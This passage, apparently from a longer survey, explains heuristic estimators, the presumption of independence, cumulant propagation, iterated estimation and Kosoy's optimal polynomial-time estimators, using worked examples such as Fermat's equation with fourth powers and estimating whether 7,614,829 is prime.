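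The agent estimates rewards instead of pricing sentences, so its estimates need not fit together as probabilities. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* leaves open whether a modified criterion could imply coherence. It also conjectures that one could construct such an agent from a logical inductor by adding random or pseudorandom choices.

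## Estimating a quantity without a market

In a market or a mixture, a forecaster gains influence by being right about earlier questions. People can also estimate a quantity by reasoning from its definition, without any record of similar questions. Christiano and colleagues want to formalise this with a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments and outputs a best guess at the expression's value. The estimator gives a number from the start and revises it as arguments come in, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof.

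Its default is the *presumption of independence*, which treats two events as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. For example, about one number in ln N is prime near N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with all other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The default gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate falls to nearly zero once someone points out that one of the two numbers is always even.

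### Fermat's equation with fourth powers

Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. They take b to be at most a, so a⁴ + b⁴ is one of the a⁴ numbers from a⁴ + 1 to 2a⁴. Exactly a of these numbers have the form a⁴ + b⁴, and about 0.19a of them, rounded down, are fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, the chance that some number has both is about 0.19a, rounded down and then divided by a³. For a = 6 this is 1/216, or about 0.5%. For smaller a it is zero, because the range contains no fourth power. Over all values of a, the chance of a solution comes to 2.8%.

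Four arguments then change the estimate:

1. For a = 6, the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401. The difference 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105 lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴, so there is no solution with a = 6. The estimate falls to 2.3%.
2. If a and b share a factor, dividing by it gives a smaller solution. Only numbers with no factor in common with a can therefore give a new solution, and on average these make up 6/π², or 61%, of the range. The estimate falls to 1.4%.
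3. Numbers of both kinds are more common near the bottom of the range, which makes a coincidence about 18% more likely. The estimate rises to 1.7%.
4. A fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. If 5 divides a, the numbers of both kinds that remain after the second argument all leave a remainder of 1, so a match is four times as likely. Otherwise it is 0.8 times as likely. The average effect is a factor of 4/3, and the estimate rises to 2.2%.

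Checking more small cases soon lowers the probability of a solution to about 0.01%. These figures cover only chance coincidence, not the risk that someone will discover a new connection.

That risk is serious with cubes. The same method predicts infinitely many solutions of a³ + b³ = c³, about three of them with a and b up to a million, but a search finds none. An identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a harder argument shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none, so the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The method does better with a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, for which it predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

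### Six properties and the best known attempt

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
3. Given a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, it never gives X a negative estimate, whatever other arguments it receives.
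4. Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments does not change its estimates.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They know of no estimator with all six, and no proof that the six are incompatible. Respecting proofs is easy on its own, since an estimator could output the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. But suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint rule then estimates each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

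*Cumulant propagation* has every property except respect for proofs. It estimates the average output of a calculation made of additions and multiplications, when the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. It works through the calculation step by step, tracking averages, covariances and higher *cumulants*, which measure how three or more quantities vary together beyond what smaller groups of them explain. The arguments list which cumulants to track, and the method assumes the rest are zero. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number tracked, so it is efficient if the list is short.

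Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the method has tracked a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not the covariance of X and Z. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square cannot be negative. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would violate the second property, because the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. For missing higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

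### Misleading arguments

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with no reason to favor either value. The estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues do not require every argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth.

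More arguments may not help either. One example is the infinite sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over x = 1, 2, 3, …, where each f(x) is 1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. Such a sum almost surely has a finite value, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms to minus infinity. If each argument computes one term, someone who picks only positive terms can push the estimate as high as they like, and an opponent who picks only negative terms can then push it as low as they like. A similar example exists for a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1.

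Letting two sides take turns does not solve the problem. Suppose f(x) is 2 for a random third of the numbers and −1 for the rest. The kth positive term comes at about x = 3k and adds 0.96/k^(2/3), while the kth negative term comes at about x = 1.5k and subtracts 0.76/k^(2/3). Each round raises the estimate by about 0.2/k^(2/3), and these increases add up to infinity. So the approach has no general guarantee after finitely many arguments. Christiano and colleagues hope such failures affect only badly behaved quantities, and say their project would otherwise be in doubt.

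### Deduction, sampling and logical induction

Suppose an estimator expects the terms of a sum to average 0. The sum has 2^256 terms, and a thousand chosen at random all turn out to be 7. Extrapolating from this sample gives a total near 7 · 2^256. A purely deductive estimator corrects only the thousand terms it has seen, which raises its estimate by 7,000. Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic reasoning needs both sampling and deduction. They study deduction separately because it can show why a quantity has the value it does, and because sampling fails for rare events. For example, distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples.

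Logical induction belongs with sampling in this division. A logical inductor would not automatically raise its price for the twin prime conjecture after seeing the argument about N/(ln N)². It would learn to trust such arguments only after they had predicted other results well. Christiano and colleagues think theories of inductive reasoning may help people judge a proposed estimator but do not supply one.

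More recent work compares deductive estimates directly with sampling. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu began this research, set out to outperform random sampling (*Competing with sampling*). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that cumulant propagation does this when estimating the average loss of wide neural networks with random weights. The method can therefore be accurate on typical cases of this kind even though it sometimes gives impossible answers. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about related work, describes a more general conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, which holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the quantity's structure can do at least as well.

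Random weights are a favourable case, because nobody selected them for a purpose that might create hidden connections. For trained networks, the 2026 paper's version of the conjecture assumes that the estimator also receives the training history. The conjecture would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### Sentences that nobody can prove

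A heuristic estimator does not need a proof, so it can give a firm answer to a question that no proof will settle. Let f be a function with no apparent structure whose values are all 0 or 1, and consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1. By the presumption of independence, the claim is almost certainly true. But a proof would have to use some special structure in f, and there may be none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that ordinary unprovable truths like this are common.

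The consistency of ZFC is harder to judge. ZFC allows infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. On the other hand, the axioms describe how to build a hierarchy of sets that might satisfy them all. Nobody can say how an estimator should weigh these two arguments without having a working one. Logical induction doesn't require weighing them, because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of any consistent sentence above zero.

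Self-reference limits any estimator whose estimates for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let G be the statement that no list of arguments can bring G's estimate close to 1 and keep it there whatever further arguments are added. If G is true, the estimator can never become securely confident in it, and if G is false, some list of arguments would make the estimator securely confident in a falsehood. Christiano and his co-authors expect that for some such sentences, arguments would push the estimate up and down forever, whereas a logical inductor's price for χ_n on day n settles near 50 cents.

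### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

A logical inductor's price for a sentence approaches its own expected later price. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose an exact version of this condition in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit in the sum is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78. The condition, *iterated estimation*, requires that after the first proof, the estimator's estimate of what it will estimate after the second equal its current estimate, 90.5.

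A program could meet this condition by a trick, recognising expressions that describe its own later estimates and returning its current one. The 2024 paper therefore also considers requiring the errors to average zero over a distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For products of jointly normal variables, finding a linear estimator that meets these requirements is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. For the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without minus signs, linear regression produces an accurate estimator, but it gives some positive matrices a negative permanent. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

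### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

A different use of averages is to require only that no other efficient program have a noticeably smaller error. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, motivates this with a bet on whether the number on a passing car, 7,614,829, is prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to between a fifth and a quarter. That is a reasonable probability for someone who has no time for further division. (The number is 271 × 28,099.)

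Formally, for each size k there is a probability distribution over questions x, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P, which runs in time polynomial in k, is *optimal* if for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) is a small error term. In the simplest version, ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k^d for every d.

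Suppose someone draws a secret z at random and publishes f(z), where f is a *one-way function*, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The task is to estimate a bit of information about z that no efficient program can predict from f(z) noticeably better than a coin toss. Always estimating 1/2 is then optimal, with an error of 1/4. Such problems exist if one-way functions do.

Kosoy shows that optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, add up for mutually exclusive events, and multiply for events that are independent in a computational sense. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem agree closely on average, whereas two logical inductors can assign different limiting prices to the same undecidable sentence.

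### When optimal estimators exist

Kosoy proves two general existence theorems, both with a weaker error term that also depends on the time budget t. The first covers every problem of this form, even one whose answers no program can compute, but its estimator needs an *advice string* for each size and budget. The string contains the best program within a length limit, and a limit proportional to the logarithms of the size and budget is enough. The estimator runs fast once it has the advice, but finding the advice may take a great deal of computation or be impossible.

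The second theorem needs no advice if an efficient program can generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The one-way function problem qualifies, because whoever draws z knows the bit. The estimator tries all programs of up to ℓ bits on ℓ⁴ generated questions, chooses the one with the smallest squared error, and runs it on the real question. This procedure takes polynomial time if ℓ grows logarithmically, but even with ℓ = 20 it tests about two million programs on 160,000 questions each, which is more than 300 billion runs.

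For such problems, we can calculate a guarantee at a finite stage. If the generated answers are exact, the standard error bound for a finite list of hypotheses applies. With 95% probability, the program chosen in this example has an average squared error at most about 0.015 above that of the best 20-bit program with the same time limit. The existence theorems give a much weaker guarantee. For each rival, they only bound the sum of ε(k, t)/(t log t) over all budgets t by M · log log p(k), for some constant M and polynomial p. An excess error of 0.01 at every budget up to 10^100 steps adds only about 0.04 to that sum.

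Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose there is only one question for each k. The program that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1 are both efficient, and for each k one of them has no error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as either program, so it must be almost perfectly accurate for large k. If no efficient program can be that accurate, no optimal estimator exists. This rules out the sequences for which logical inductors give their most distinctive results. For example, if the digits of π at positions Ack(n, n) are pseudorandom, a logical inductor's price on day n for the claim that the nth of these digits has a particular value tends to 10 cents. An estimator that always outputs 10% is not optimal in Kosoy's sense, because for each n it has more error than one of the two constant programs.

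Kosoy also leaves aside sentences that may never be decided. A bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime takes a known amount of time to settle. But a bet that no odd perfect number exists may never be settled, and the standard axioms of set theory cannot decide the continuum hypothesis. Self-reference causes no paradox, because the definition fixes the problem before comparing estimators. If an estimator P is asked whether its own output is below 1/2, its error is at least 1/4. Another program can run P and always answer correctly, so P is not optimal for that problem.
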